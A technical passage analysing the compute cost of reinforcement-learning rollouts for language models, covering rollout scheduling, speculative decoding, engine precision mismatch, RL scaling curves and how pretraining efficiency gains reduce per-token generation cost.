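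The SortedRL tests also show that filling slots can save much less time than the idle share suggests. In the baseline, 74% of slot time was empty. One version of SortedRL cut this to 5.8% but raised throughput by only 7.6%, partly because it discarded unfinished text at every update and restarted those rollouts. A version that kept the text cut empty slot time to 3.4% and raised throughput by 39.5%, still far below the 3.7-fold gain that counting slots would suggest. On the logic puzzles, this faster version's answers also grew very long and its score collapsed, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to training on text from older policies.

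RhymeRL, from He and colleagues, predicts how long answers will be from their length on the previous pass through the dataset, then ranks the tasks by length and divides them into groups. In one step, the first worker gets the shortest group and the last worker gets the longest. The order reverses in the next step, so each worker has a similar total over the two steps. Workers that finish early move on to the next step immediately, which means training on rollouts that are one update old. This made training 1.43 times as fast on maths and 1.41 times as fast on code. The ranking was fairly reliable, as only 16% of maths answers fell into a longer group than predicted.

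### Drafting several tokens at once

Speculative decoding drafts the next few tokens with a faster method, then has the policy check them together. Suppose the policy has written "The total is" and a small draft model proposes "12", "apples", "per" and "box". The policy processes all four in one pass, much as it would a prompt, and samples its own token at each position. Its first two samples match the draft, but its third is "in" instead of "per". The engine keeps "12 apples in" and discards "box", which was drafted to follow "per". If a pass takes 40 milliseconds and drafting takes 8, these three tokens take 48 milliseconds instead of the 120 needed for three separate passes.

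This check preserves the policy's output distribution because every token the engine keeps is one that the policy sampled from the text so far. A bad draft wastes time but can't alter the answer. Another rule gives the same guarantee and accepts more drafts. If the policy gives a drafted token probability p and the draft model gave it q, the engine accepts the token with probability

min(1, p ÷ q).

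After a rejection, the engine samples from the tokens to which the draft model gave too little probability, in proportion to p − q. Suppose the policy gives "in" 60% and "per" 40%, while the draft model gives them 80% and 20%. The engine accepts a drafted "in" three-quarters of the time, so "in" appears in 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% of cases. The 20% of cases in which it rejects "in" become "per". It always accepts a drafted "per", which adds another 20%, so "per" appears in 40% of cases and the output matches the policy's probabilities exactly.

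Checking drafted tokens adds little time only while memory traffic limits decoding. With 128 rollouts on an engine and four drafted tokens each, the policy processes at least 512 tokens per pass. An H100 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 295 tokens per load of the weights, ignoring the caches. Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found in *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* that 128 rollouts per worker was a common starting point in production. At that batch size, ordinary speculation on a 32-billion-parameter model brought no gain or slowed generation. Speculation becomes more useful as rollouts finish and the batch shrinks, when the longest answers are delaying the step.

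SpecActor handles large batches by putting the draft model and the policy on separate GPUs. The draft model continues without waiting for each check, so the policy's GPUs can check drafts almost continuously. Running ahead means more drafted text is wasted when the policy rejects a token, so the system limits how far ahead the draft model can get. Later in the rollout phase, as GPUs become free, the system uses them to run several draft methods on the same long rollout and takes whichever finishes first.

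On average, SpecActor made rollouts 2.0 to 2.4 times as fast and whole training runs 1.4 to 2.3 times as fast. A whole-run speedup of 2.3 times needs an unusual workload. Even with the best rollout speedup Cheng and colleagues report, 2.7 times, rollouts would have to take about 90% of training time, and they put that share at 75% to 80%. At 80%, the whole run would be only 2.0 times as fast.

### Where the drafts come from

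RhymeRL uses the policy's own past answers as drafts. For each task, it stores the answers from the previous pass in a suffix tree, an index that quickly finds where a sequence of tokens occurred before. The engine looks up the last seven tokens, or as few as three if it finds no match, and proposes the text that followed them last time. When past answers continue in different ways, it chooses the continuation with the highest total reward, because training makes such answers more likely. It starts by drafting two tokens, lengthens the draft by two each time a whole draft is accepted, up to 32, and returns to two after a rejection.

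The policy accepted 65% to 79% of these tokens. Adding this speculation to the length scheduling made training a further 1.50 times as fast on maths and 1.40 times as fast on code. The index runs on CPUs, so drafting takes no GPU time.

RhymeRL reuses past answers as drafts, so it depends on repeated passes through the dataset and has no drafts on the first pass. Although He and colleagues assume 50 to 100 passes, Cheng and colleagues describe one or two as common, which leaves few past answers to reuse.

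Draft models have a different problem. Developers usually train them to imitate one fixed version of the policy, and each update moves the policy further away. If the policy accepts each token independently with probability a, a draft of k tokens yields on average

(1 − a^(k+1)) ÷ (1 − a)

tokens per pass, including the one the policy supplies itself. With four drafted tokens, the yield falls from 3.4 to 2.3 as acceptance falls from 80% to 60%. He and colleagues found that training the draft model alongside the policy didn't keep its drafts consistently accurate.

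A system called TLT nevertheless takes this approach, using GPUs that would otherwise be idle to update the draft model. The survey by Gholipour and colleagues reports an end-to-end speedup of 1.7 to 2.1 times for models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The speedup depends on idle GPUs, so a system that already keeps its GPUs busy would benefit less. Another option in the survey is to draft with a lower-precision copy of the policy, which a team can remake after every update.

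### Fewer bits and smaller caches

Storing weights in fewer bits reduces the data an engine must read for each token. For a 70-billion-parameter model, going from 2 bytes per weight to 1 cuts the reading time on an H100 from 42 milliseconds to 21, and going to half a byte cuts it to about 10. Smaller weights help less once the caches make up most of the data read.

Experiments rarely test low precision separately from other changes. For example, when Wu and colleagues moved LlamaRL's generation to 8-bit numbers, they also changed how they divided the model among GPUs. Some methods in the survey use 8-bit numbers for generation, and one uses 4-bit weights.

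Engines can also store the cache for a shared prompt once per group. With eight rollouts, sharing saves 15% of the cache if the prompt is 2,000 tokens and each answer is 10,000, but 73% if an agent starts from 10,000 tokens of code and writes 2,000 per rollout. Sharing works only if the rollouts run on the same engine. Since answers to the same task tend to have similar lengths, this can put several of the longest rollouts on that engine.

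When memory runs out, the engine evicts some rollouts' caches and has to restore them later. Gao and colleagues measured this effect on an 8-billion-parameter model with answers of up to 32,000 tokens. Splitting each copy of the model over two GPUs instead of one left more room for caches. Evictions in short rounds fell by 21%, and those rounds took 768 seconds instead of 1,029. Long rounds became 10% slower because the GPUs had to exchange more data. Dropping or compressing parts of the cache would also free memory, but the policy would generate text from an incomplete record of its earlier text.

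### When the two engines disagree

The generating and training engines can assign different probabilities to the same token even when they hold the same weights. They run different code, group calculations differently and may store numbers at different precision, so their rounding errors differ. For example, the training engine might calculate a probability of 49% for a sampled token to which the generating engine gave a probability of 50%. The rollout is then slightly off-policy even though it isn't stale.

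Small differences between the log-probabilities computed by the generation engine and the trainer add up over a long rollout. Suppose each token's log-probability is off by about 0.01, with independent errors that average zero. Over 10,000 tokens, the typical total error is 0.01 × √10,000 = 1, which puts the probability of the whole rollout off by a factor of about 2.7. Low-precision generation makes the mismatch larger. Exact speculative decoding doesn't remove it, because it guarantees that samples follow the generation engine's distribution, not the trainer's.

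The survey warns that this mismatch can destabilize training, especially when combined with stale data. The evidence from failed runs is indirect. Hou and colleagues avoided the collapse of standard GRPO by ignoring tokens with extreme importance ratios. Stale rollouts and numerical differences both produce such ratios, so the result doesn't show which one caused the collapse. A cleaner test would train on only fresh rollouts and vary only the precision.

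The repairs in the survey follow two main approaches. The first records the probabilities at generation and corrects for the difference with importance ratios, as trainers do for stale data. Some methods also reject samples whose ratios are extreme. One adjusts the correction for each batch according to the effective sample size,

(sum of weights)² ÷ sum of squared weights,

which falls when a few samples dominate the update. The second approach brings the trainer closer to the generator. One system with 4-bit generation applies the same rounding in the trainer's forward pass, and another uses 8-bit numbers for both generation and training. Matching the engines avoids some of the noise that importance ratios add, but the update then has to tolerate the lower precision.

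### From faster rollouts to shorter steps

TAILROLL acts on rollouts after they have started, because knowing their lengths in advance barely helped in the same study. It checks the engines every three seconds and can move a rollout from a busy engine to a less busy one. The new engine rebuilds the cache from the text, which is about ten times as fast per token as decoding. Moving a rollout with 4,000 tokens therefore takes about as long as decoding 400. TAILROLL can also stop one of the longest rollouts once at least three others in its group have finished, and it excludes the partial answer from training. The table shows results for a 14-billion-parameter model.

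| Workload | Idle engine time before | Idle engine time after | Change in rollout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths, 16,000-token limit | 20.8% | 5.5% | −33.9% |
| Competition maths, 8,000-token limit | 17.5% | 9.1% | −23.6% |
| Code agent, replayed | 27.8% | 12.3% | −4.0% |
| Mixture of tasks | 24.9% | 14.5% | −3.2% |
| Production lengths | 31.2% | 8.8% | +0.9% |

Idle time fell sharply in every row, but rollouts became much faster only on maths. In the maths runs, about 270 rollouts were still running alongside the longest one at the 8,000-token limit, so moving some of them away let it decode faster. With the production lengths, only a few rollouts were still running near the end, so moving them did little to speed up the longest one.

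In the best maths result, rollout time fell by 33.9%, from 1,946 to 1,287 seconds, but the full step time fell by only 22.0%, from 3,135 to 2,447 seconds. Rollouts had taken 62% of the step, so by Amdahl's law the cut in rollout time should shorten the step by 21.0%. The rest of the saving came from other phases, which took 29 seconds less. However, the fastest engine in the TAILROLL run decoded 1.6 times as fast as the slowest, which exceeds the study's own limit of 1.3 for a fair comparison.

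When two methods shorten the same long rollouts, their savings overlap. At the 8,000-token limit, moving rollouts alone cut rollout time by 12.3%, and stopping them alone cut it by 25.0%. If the gains multiplied, combining the methods would cut it by 34%. The full system, which combines them, cut it by 23.6%, slightly less than stopping alone. The policies also learned differently in each run, which changed the answer lengths and may explain part of the shortfall.

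RhymeRL's gains can be multiplied together because He and colleagues measured each one on top of the last. Length scheduling gave a gain of 1.43 times on maths, assigning more GPUs to long answers multiplied that by 1.10, and speculation multiplied it by another 1.50, for a total of about 2.4 times. Such measurements are rare for combinations of different kinds of method. Only two of the 21 pairs of technique families in the survey by Gholipour and colleagues have a measured gain for adding one to the other.

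Some of these methods also interfere with each other. Asynchronous training widens the gap between the policy that produced a draft and the one that checks it, so fewer drafts may be accepted. Low precision can also reduce acceptance, and its correction for mismatch is added to the correction for staleness from asynchronous training.

Published speedups are measured against different baselines, which is another reason not to multiply them. StreamRL, an asynchronous system in the survey, was 1.12 to 2.12 times as fast as verl, but only 1.06 to 1.41 times as fast as a baseline its developers built. A team that already has a well-tuned system should expect a speedup closer to the second range.

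Of the 80 methods in the survey, 50 have a reported gain in speed but no reported gain in learning for a given amount of rollout work. The missing evidence matters less for exact speculative decoding, which does not change the policy's distribution, than for methods that drop or shorten rollouts. On the 8,000-token maths task, stopping up to 5% of rollouts per step raised the final reward from 0.779 to 0.823 in a single 40-step run. Raising the limit to 10% lowered the reward to 0.758 and made rollouts 9.3% slower than with no stopping.

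## Scaling experiments on how many rollouts learning needs

Faster generation lowers the cost of each rollout, but an experiment's cost also depends on how many rollouts the policy needs before it is good enough. The survey by Gholipour and colleagues combines the two in the cost to target quality, C(q), which is what a team has spent when the policy first reaches quality q. If the trainer uses each rollout once,

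C(q) = rollouts needed to reach q × cost per rollout,

where the cost per rollout includes scoring it and training on it.

The survey recommends reporting C(q) as a curve, since a method that needs the least compute to reach a modest score may need a lot to reach a high one. Its clearest example is DeepScaleR, which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with answers limited to 8,000, then 16,000, then 24,000 tokens. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 28.8% to 43.1% after about 3,800 A100-hours of training. Using the 24,000-token limit throughout would have taken an estimated 70,000 A100-hours, though nobody ran that comparison.

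Of the survey's 80 methods, only 12 have measured gains in both speed and learning, while 50 have gains in speed alone and 17 in learning alone. The remaining method is backed only by a claim without numbers. All 17 prompt-filtering methods have a reported learning gain, but only five have a reported time saving. The missing times matter because the prompts left after filtering may need longer answers, which would make each rollout more expensive.

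### Fitting a curve to learning

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* describes experiments that used more than 400,000 hours on Nvidia GB200 GPUs. Most runs trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths. Every 100 steps, the researchers tested the policy on 1,000 held-out problems, and they fitted the results with

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B).

R is the pass rate after compute C, R₀ the pass rate at the start, A the ceiling, C_mid the compute that achieves half the possible gain, and B the steepness. Rearranging gives the compute needed for a fraction f of the possible gain:

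C = C_mid × (f ÷ (1 − f))^(1/B).

With B = 2, reaching 80% of the gain takes twice as much compute as C_mid, 90% takes three times as much, and 99% takes about ten times as much. The score cannot exceed A, regardless of compute.

The researchers combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and ran it for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. From three shorter repeat runs, they estimated the uncertainty in the curve's ceiling at about 0.02.

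Some choices changed the ceiling, while others changed only how quickly training approached it. In the starting recipe, computing the model's final layer at higher precision raised A from 0.52 to 0.61, so no amount of training at the lower precision would have reached a target between those values. Replacing ScaleRL's update rule with DAPO's left the ceiling about the same but lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77. If C_mid stayed the same, reaching 90% of the gain would take 3.5 times C_mid instead of 3.0.

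Raising the limit on answers from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early learning but raised the maximum performance training could reach. Larger batches had the same effect. A short trial can therefore favour shorter answers and smaller batches even when they would need more compute to reach a high target.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested the same S-shaped curve against a simpler rule in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Both fitted well, because the plateau usually appears only at budgets most teams can't afford. Predictions for maths were accurate at up to twice the compute used to fit the curves, but predictions for coding and planning were less reliable. ScaleRL also tested its predictions only up to twice the fitted compute, so neither study supports predicting the results of a run ten times as large.

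### Rollouts per problem and the compute budget

A team with a fixed budget can make more attempts at each problem, put more problems in each batch or update the weights more often. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, studied this choice with about 120,000 H200-hours of experiments on three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. They measured compute in rollouts:

C = problems per batch × rollouts per problem × updates.

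The experiments used 32 problems per batch and varied the number of rollouts per problem from 8 upwards. A curve of score against compute was fitted for each setting to find the best one at each compute budget. Runs with few rollouts per problem learned fastest at first but then levelled off, and runs with more rollouts overtook them. The best number of rollouts per problem grew with the budget until it reached a limit. For problems that the starting model solved 30% to 60% of the time, the limit was about 512, and increasing the number to 2,048 brought no further gain. The limit was lower for problems that the starting model solved at most 6% of the time, where many of the extra rollouts went to problems the model never solved, while more updates helped it improve on the few it could solve.

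Cheng, Xie and colleagues attribute the advantage of large groups to interference, in which an update that helps with one problem undoes progress on another. At equal compute, training with groups of 128 rollouts produced more even success rates across the easier problems than training with groups of 8.

ScaleRL's experiments found almost no difference between 8 and 32 rollouts per problem. They covered only the low end of the range and used fewer problems as rollouts increased to keep the batch size fixed, so the two results can both be right. The limit of 512 is also specific to one model and dataset. With 500 training problems instead of 6,000, it fell to 256 because the policy began to overfit.

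Sampling more rollouts per problem doesn't by itself raise generation's share of the cost. In an accompanying article, Cheng and colleagues note that sampling usually dominates the cost and that training compute grows in proportion to sampling. For example, 800 updates, each using 32 problems with 64 rollouts per problem, require 1.64 million rollouts, and so do 100 updates with 512 rollouts per problem. Generation takes 73% of machine time in both cases, at the utilizations assumed earlier (5% for decoding and 40% for updates).

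Larger groups can lower generation's share of machine time. A synchronous run waits for the slowest rollout at each update, so a run with 100 updates waits 100 times instead of 800. Larger groups are also less likely to give no signal because every rollout gets the same score. On problems that the policy solves 90% of the time, this happens in 43% of groups of 8 and about 0.1% of groups of 64. If the trainer skips those groups, generation takes 82% of machine time with groups of 8 and 73% with groups of 64. A bigger budget mainly raises inference's share of the whole project, by making reinforcement learning a larger part of it.

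### Ord's 100 versus 10,000

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord of the University of Oxford argues that increasing reinforcement learning compute improves a model less than letting the finished model think for longer. He says that matching the gain from 100 times as much inference compute takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. Users pay for this inference compute when the model answers, while the reinforcement learning compute goes largely to rollouts.

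The estimate comes from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both plot AIME scores against compute on a logarithmic scale spanning a factor of 100. Over that range, the score rose from about 20% to 80% with more inference compute (30 points per tenfold increase) and from about 33% to 66% with more training compute (16.5 points per tenfold increase). Ord treats the training slope as half the inference slope, so raising the score from 20% to 80% would take four tenfold increases in training compute, compared with two in inference compute.

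Small errors in reading the slopes change the result a lot. Without rounding, a 60-point gain at 16.5 points per tenfold increase takes 3.6 such increases, or a factor of about 4,300. In a later OpenAI chart covering the training of o1 and its successor o3, the score rises from 26% to 88% over a factor of 10,000, or 15.5 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, a 60-point gain takes a factor of about 7,400. The charts therefore support a figure in the thousands for these models on this benchmark.

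Ord also found that o3 matched o1 with about a third as many tokens after roughly ten times as much reinforcement learning, as the rule predicts. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3. That fits the rule only if GPT-5 used ten times as much reinforcement learning compute as o3, and Ord infers that increase from the rule itself.

A poor return on training compute can still be worthwhile, because training is a one-off cost and inference costs recur with every use. Raising reinforcement learning from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute adds about 9% to the total cost of training. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning makes training 5.5 times as expensive. In November 2025, Ord expected cheap gains to end around the point where the two are equal.

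Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that Ord's slopes rest on few data points and that training methods have improved since o1 and o3. It notes that ScaleRL's score rose more than twice as steeply as standard GRPO's, though that comparison used much less compute. If a better method doubled the slope on OpenAI's chart, the factor of 10,000 would fall to about 100.

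A commenter on Ord's essay *How well does RL scale?* (2025) notes that if reinforcement learning were less efficient by a constant factor, its curve of performance against compute, on a log scale, would shift sideways but keep its slope. Rollouts that lengthen during training could flatten the curve. While DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, the average rollout grew steadily from 500 to about 9,000 tokens. If length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows with the square of the steps, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many steps. That alone would halve the slope, even if the policy needed no more rollouts to learn. Ord agreed that longer rollouts were part of the explanation.

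Another commenter argues that reinforcement learning raises the highest score a model can reach with any amount of thinking. On this view, extra inference can't replace reinforcement learning for targets above the old model's limit, so Ord's exchange rate doesn't apply to them.

Beam has since spent more machine time on reinforcement learning than on pretraining, without its scores levelling off. This is consistent with Ord's rule, which predicts that scores keep improving but that each further gain takes more machine time.

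### Skipping prompts before generation

Several methods in the survey try to predict which prompts will give uninformative groups and skip them before generating rollouts. GRESO sets the probability of skipping each prompt from its past scores. It needed up to 3.35 times fewer rollouts for nearly the same final score (61.5 against 61.3), while generation became 2.4 times as fast and training as a whole became 2.0 times as fast. MoPPS estimates the policy's success rate on every prompt and updates the estimate with each result. It used 75% to 79% fewer rollouts, and training became 1.8 times as fast.

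Such savings depend partly on the baseline. KGPS, which also allows for success rates changing as the policy learns, used 83% fewer rollouts than DAPO's resampling. With the threefold oversampling in Olmo 3's DAPO runs, perfect prediction would have saved 67% of the rollouts without improving the updates. At the assumed utilizations, that would cut machine time by 59% and lower generation's share of that time from 89% to 73%. A team that uses plain GRPO has no resampling to avoid, so its saving would probably differ.

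Jiang and colleagues note that methods which predict from past scores also can't start filtering until the second pass through the data. In their runs with 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models, the first pass already produced about 80% of the final gain. *ThinkPrior* (2026) counts the rollouts that build up the score history as part of such a method's cost.

Their own method, VIGOR, chooses which prompts get more rollouts within a single step. It runs a few rollouts on every prompt, then runs more on the prompts with the most varied scores. For example, a team could start with 4 rollouts on each of 64 prompts, add 8 on each of the 32 with the most varied scores, and then add 16 on each of the top 16. Each round uses 256 rollouts, and the last 16 prompts end up with 28 each. VIGOR reached the target score with up to 2.3 times fewer rollouts on maths and 1.49 times fewer on code.

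However, four attempts are a weak test. A policy that solves a prompt 10% of the time will fail all four attempts in 66% of cases, and the prompt would probably be dropped even though it could have been useful for training. In a synchronous system with many machines, three rounds could also mean waiting for slow rollouts three times per step.

ScaleRL permanently removed prompts once the policy solved them at least 90% of the time, which raised the policy's performance ceiling. The survey warns that permanent removal hides any later decline on those prompts, so some methods retest them or only reduce their share of rollouts.

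### Choosing and reusing finished rollouts

PODS generates a large batch of rollouts and trains only on the subset whose scores vary most. This saves update time but not the cost of generating the unused rollouts. The table compares the options for one prompt, assuming the same utilizations and rollouts of equal length.

| Approach | Rollouts generated | Rollouts trained on | Relative machine time | Generation's share |
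|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use every rollout | 64 | 64 | 100 | 73% |
| Choose after generation | 64 | 16 | 80 | 91% |
| Generate fewer | 16 | 16 | 25 | 73% |

PODS reached its best accuracy at least 1.7 times as fast as its baseline, although at these utilizations even instant updates would make a step only 1.38 times as fast. Either updates took a larger share of the time in those runs, or the policy also learned more per step from the selected rollouts. In the second case, selection lowers the cost of reaching a target quality because training takes fewer steps.

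Replay can also reduce generation. POPO replaces uninformative groups with older, informative ones and corrects for their age. It matched methods that generate replacements while using about 30% as many rollouts. *Prompt replay* (2026) stores only the useful prompts and generates new answers to them, which keeps the data current but saves less per prompt.

*Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (Sheng, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests how much a fresh copy of the starting model can learn from an archive of old rollouts. Repeating the original updates on the saved data failed, and the copy's score on one maths benchmark fell to nearly zero by step 100. Reinforcement learning subtracts the average score from each rollout's score, and the effect of this cancels out only if the rollouts come from the current policy. Once the copy differed slightly from the original, the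 subtraction pushed the two further apart.

Training the copy to imitate every saved rollout, right or wrong, worked much better. With one update per batch, in the original order, the copy closely followed the original learning curve. Repeatedly training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on the last of 1,000 batches brought it within one percentage point of the final result on three benchmarks. That batch held 0.1% of the rollouts, but generating it required a policy that had already learned from the other 999 batches. Saved rollouts therefore make a second model cheap to train but don't reduce the cost of the first run.

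### From maths problems to agents

Most of this evidence comes from small models that answer maths questions in a single turn. Of the 29 methods in the survey with a measured learning gain, only six were tested on tasks with several turns. Filtering relies on a single pass-or-fail score, and groups behave differently when agents earn partial credit. When episodes are long and rewards are sparse, almost every group may contain no successes.

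*How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that the best use of compute may also differ. It reports training an 8-billion-parameter model on maths and code with varying numbers of environments, tasks and rollouts per task. Spreading the same number of rollouts over 256 environments instead of 8 gave the steepest improvement. Adding rollouts per task gave the weakest improvement, which shrank further when runs had equal token or compute budgets. Cheng, Xie and colleagues kept their problem set fixed in the main experiments, so their advice to use more rollouts per problem applies to teams that can't easily add tasks.

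The shape of the learning curve may transfer better than the number of rollouts. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Hilton and colleagues, which found that longer tasks multiply the compute needed by a constant but don't change how fast it grows with the target. It is still unclear whether this holds for large language-model agents. The best group size almost certainly doesn't transfer unchanged, since SAO trained GLM-5.2 with one rollout per task, while groups of up to 512 worked best on the easier maths problems.

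## Which pretraining efficiency gains lower rollout cost

Reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained base model, and the choice of base model can change both how many rollouts an experiment needs and how much each one costs. Training a base model to a given quality has become much cheaper. How much this lowers rollout costs depends on where the efficiency gain comes from and how the developer uses it.

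### Defining and measuring the gain

A pretraining efficiency gain of g means a new method reaches the same loss (average error in predicting the next token) or benchmark score with 1/g of the training compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, let g vary with scale, so if the old method uses compute C, the new one needs C ÷ g(C).

Estimates of the pace of algorithmic progress differ widely. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* compared 231 models and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed the gains from 2012 to 2023 using small experiments and extrapolation, and got a slower rate. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes training runs that combined model recipes and text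 collections from successive years, and gives a still slower rate. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 essay by Anson Ho, gives a much higher best guess that includes post-training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times a year. The highest estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit. It tracks the least training compute any model has needed to reach each level of capability.

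| Estimate | Gain per year | Time for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Podcast, 2019–2025, small models | 1.57× | 5.1 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 2.1× | 3.1 years |
| Epoch AI, pretraining | 2.8× | 2.2 years |
| Epoch AI, all training | 10× | 1 year |
| MIRI | 60× | 7 months |

The two lowest figures are based on controlled runs with small models. The higher ones are based on judgement or on comparisons of released models, which differ in many ways at once.

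Much of the gain also depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared Transformers, the design behind current language models, with LSTMs, the design they replaced. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. They extrapolated that the early Transformer's advantage would be 352-fold at 2023 compute budgets. The switch to Transformers and a better division of compute between model size and data account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. Most of the other changes they tested gave less than a twofold gain each. These gains overlapped, so the combined gain was 7.9-fold rather than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

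A researcher who tests ideas on small models therefore sees much slower progress than the headline rate. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that efficiency improved 3,360-fold over the whole period at 2023 compute budgets, but perhaps only 20-fold at 10^16 operations.

### What each kind of gain does to rollouts

A method can help pretraining without helping generation, or the reverse. Dwarkesh Podcast notes that its measure gives no credit for grouped-query attention, which shares cached keys and values. This sharing keeps the KV cache of Llama 3 70B at 320 KiB per token instead of 2.5 MiB, and long rollouts would be far more expensive without it. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers brought the largest pretraining gain, but it also replaced the LSTM's fixed-size memory with a cache that grows with the length of the text.

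| Source of the gain | Effect on pretraining compute | Cost per generated token | Rollouts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer active parameters (mixture of experts) | About 2× less | Lower, though large batches still read most weights | Little direct effect |
| Smaller KV cache | Almost none | Lower, mostly in long rollouts | Little direct effect |
| Lower precision | Same operations, done faster | Lower | More if it destabilizes learning |
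| Built-in draft head | Almost none | Lower, mostly in small batches | No change if checking is exact |
| Better data | 12× less over six years, in small models | Unchanged at the same size | Often fewer, though they may be longer |
| Better optimizer or normalization | Under 2× less each | Unchanged at the same size | Unchanged if the base model is no better |
| Better split between model size and data | Up to 3.7× less by 2023 | Lower if the model shrinks | Depends on the smaller model |

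Beam combines several of the routes in the first four rows. It uses 4.7% of its parameters for each token, runs at low precision and comes with a 1.93-billion-parameter draft model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* says Beam needs a third to a quarter of the inference compute of many models in its class. A dense model of the same size would need about 21 times as many operations per token, but Beam does not decode 21 times faster, because the tokens in a large batch use different experts and the engine still has to read most of the weights.

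A better optimizer does not lower rollout cost by itself. If a team uses one to train the same model to the same loss in half the time, each later rollout costs the same as before. Rollouts benefit only if the team uses the savings to build a smaller or better model.

### Why a tenfold gain makes tokens only 3.2 times cheaper

Pretraining takes about 6ND operations for a model with N parameters and D training tokens. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found that the best N and D both grow roughly as the square root of compute. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same rule.

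Suppose a new method reaches the old loss with a tenth of the pretraining compute. The best model for that smaller budget has √10, or about 3.2, times fewer parameters and trains on 3.2 times fewer tokens. Both reductions lower pretraining compute, but only the smaller parameter count lowers the compute needed to generate a token, which therefore falls by a factor of 3.2 rather than ten. The compute for weight updates in reinforcement learning also falls by a factor of 3.2.

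If s is the share of an experiment's cost that goes to reinforcement learning, the whole experiment becomes cheaper by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − s) ÷ g + s ÷ √g).

If an experiment's cost of 100 units is split evenly between pretraining and rollouts, a tenfold gain in pretraining efficiency cuts the pretraining cost from 50 to 5 and the rollout cost from 50 to 15.8. The total falls to 20.8, which makes the experiment 4.8 times cheaper, and the rollout share rises to 76%. A hundredfold gain would make the experiment 18 times cheaper.

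The combined saving depends on the initial split between pretraining and reinforcement learning. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining, so a tenfold gain would reduce the total compute for the two stages by a factor of 9.3. The factor would be 8.5 with the machine-time split of Olmo 3's largest reasoning model and 4.0 with Beam's. Reinforcement learning's share would rise in every case, from 8% to 22% for Olmo 3 and from 69% to 88% for Beam.

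Most reinforcement learning experiments start from an existing base model, so they don't include pretraining. More efficient pretraining doesn't lower the cost of such an experiment until someone trains a smaller base model of equal quality, and then it lowers the cost by at most a factor of 3.2.

The calculation makes several assumptions:

- The new method leaves the square-root rule intact. The Chinchilla result itself did not, since it replaced earlier advice that favoured larger models and less data, and so it shrank models by more than this rule would predict.
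- The cost of a token is proportional to the number of parameters. That fails for long rollouts, where the cache dominates. If a developer shrinks depth and width in proportion, as Gundlach and colleagues did in their experiments, the cache shrinks only with the two-thirds power of N. Reading it becomes 2.2 times cheaper, and the evenly split experiment 3.5 times cheaper.
- The smaller model needs as many rollouts as the larger one, of the same length, to reach the target. Equal loss doesn't guarantee this.

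Developers can also use the gain in other ways. The table applies four of them to the evenly split experiment.

| Use of a tenfold gain | Pretraining | Each generated token | Whole experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, a tenth of the training tokens | 10× cheaper | Unchanged | 1.8× cheaper |
| Smaller model, best size for its budget | 10× cheaper | 3.2× cheaper | 4.8× cheaper |
| Half that size, trained for longer | 8.1× cheaper | 6.3× cheaper | 7.1× cheaper |
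| Stronger model of the same size | Unchanged | Unchanged | At most 2× cheaper |

The third row uses the Chinchilla formula for loss, E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β, with an illustrative exponent of 0.34 for both terms. Halving the model then requires about 2.5 times as many training tokens, which raises pretraining compute by 24%. The efficiency gain accounts for only part of the 7.1, because halving the model would have saved 13% under the old method too.

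In the last row, the developer spends the same amount on pretraining but gets a better base model. The experiment becomes cheaper only if that model needs fewer rollouts. If it needs a third as many, the total cost falls by a factor of 1.5. Even if it needed none, the cost would fall only by a factor of 2, because pretraining makes up half of the original total.

### When a better base model needs fewer rollouts

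A base model that never solves a problem gives GRPO nothing to learn from, because a group of rollouts is useful only if it contains both successes and failures. With groups of eight, 8% of groups are useful when the policy succeeds 1% of the time, and 34% are when it succeeds 5% of the time. The better model therefore gets over four times as many useful groups from the same number of rollouts. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning on language models began to work partly because better data had made base models good enough to earn some reward from the start.

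*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compares two Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, one general and one specialized in maths. Before reinforcement learning, the maths model solved 50.5% of the test problems at least once in eight attempts, and the general model solved 18.2%. A group of eight rollouts would therefore have contained no success on about half the problems for the maths model and 82% for the general model, at the same cost per token. A method that moves rollouts between prompts raised the general model's average score to 23.4%, compared with 5.6% for ordinary training with small groups in the same time. The maths model gained less from the method, scoring 34.5% compared with 32.1%, because it wasted fewer rollouts to begin with.

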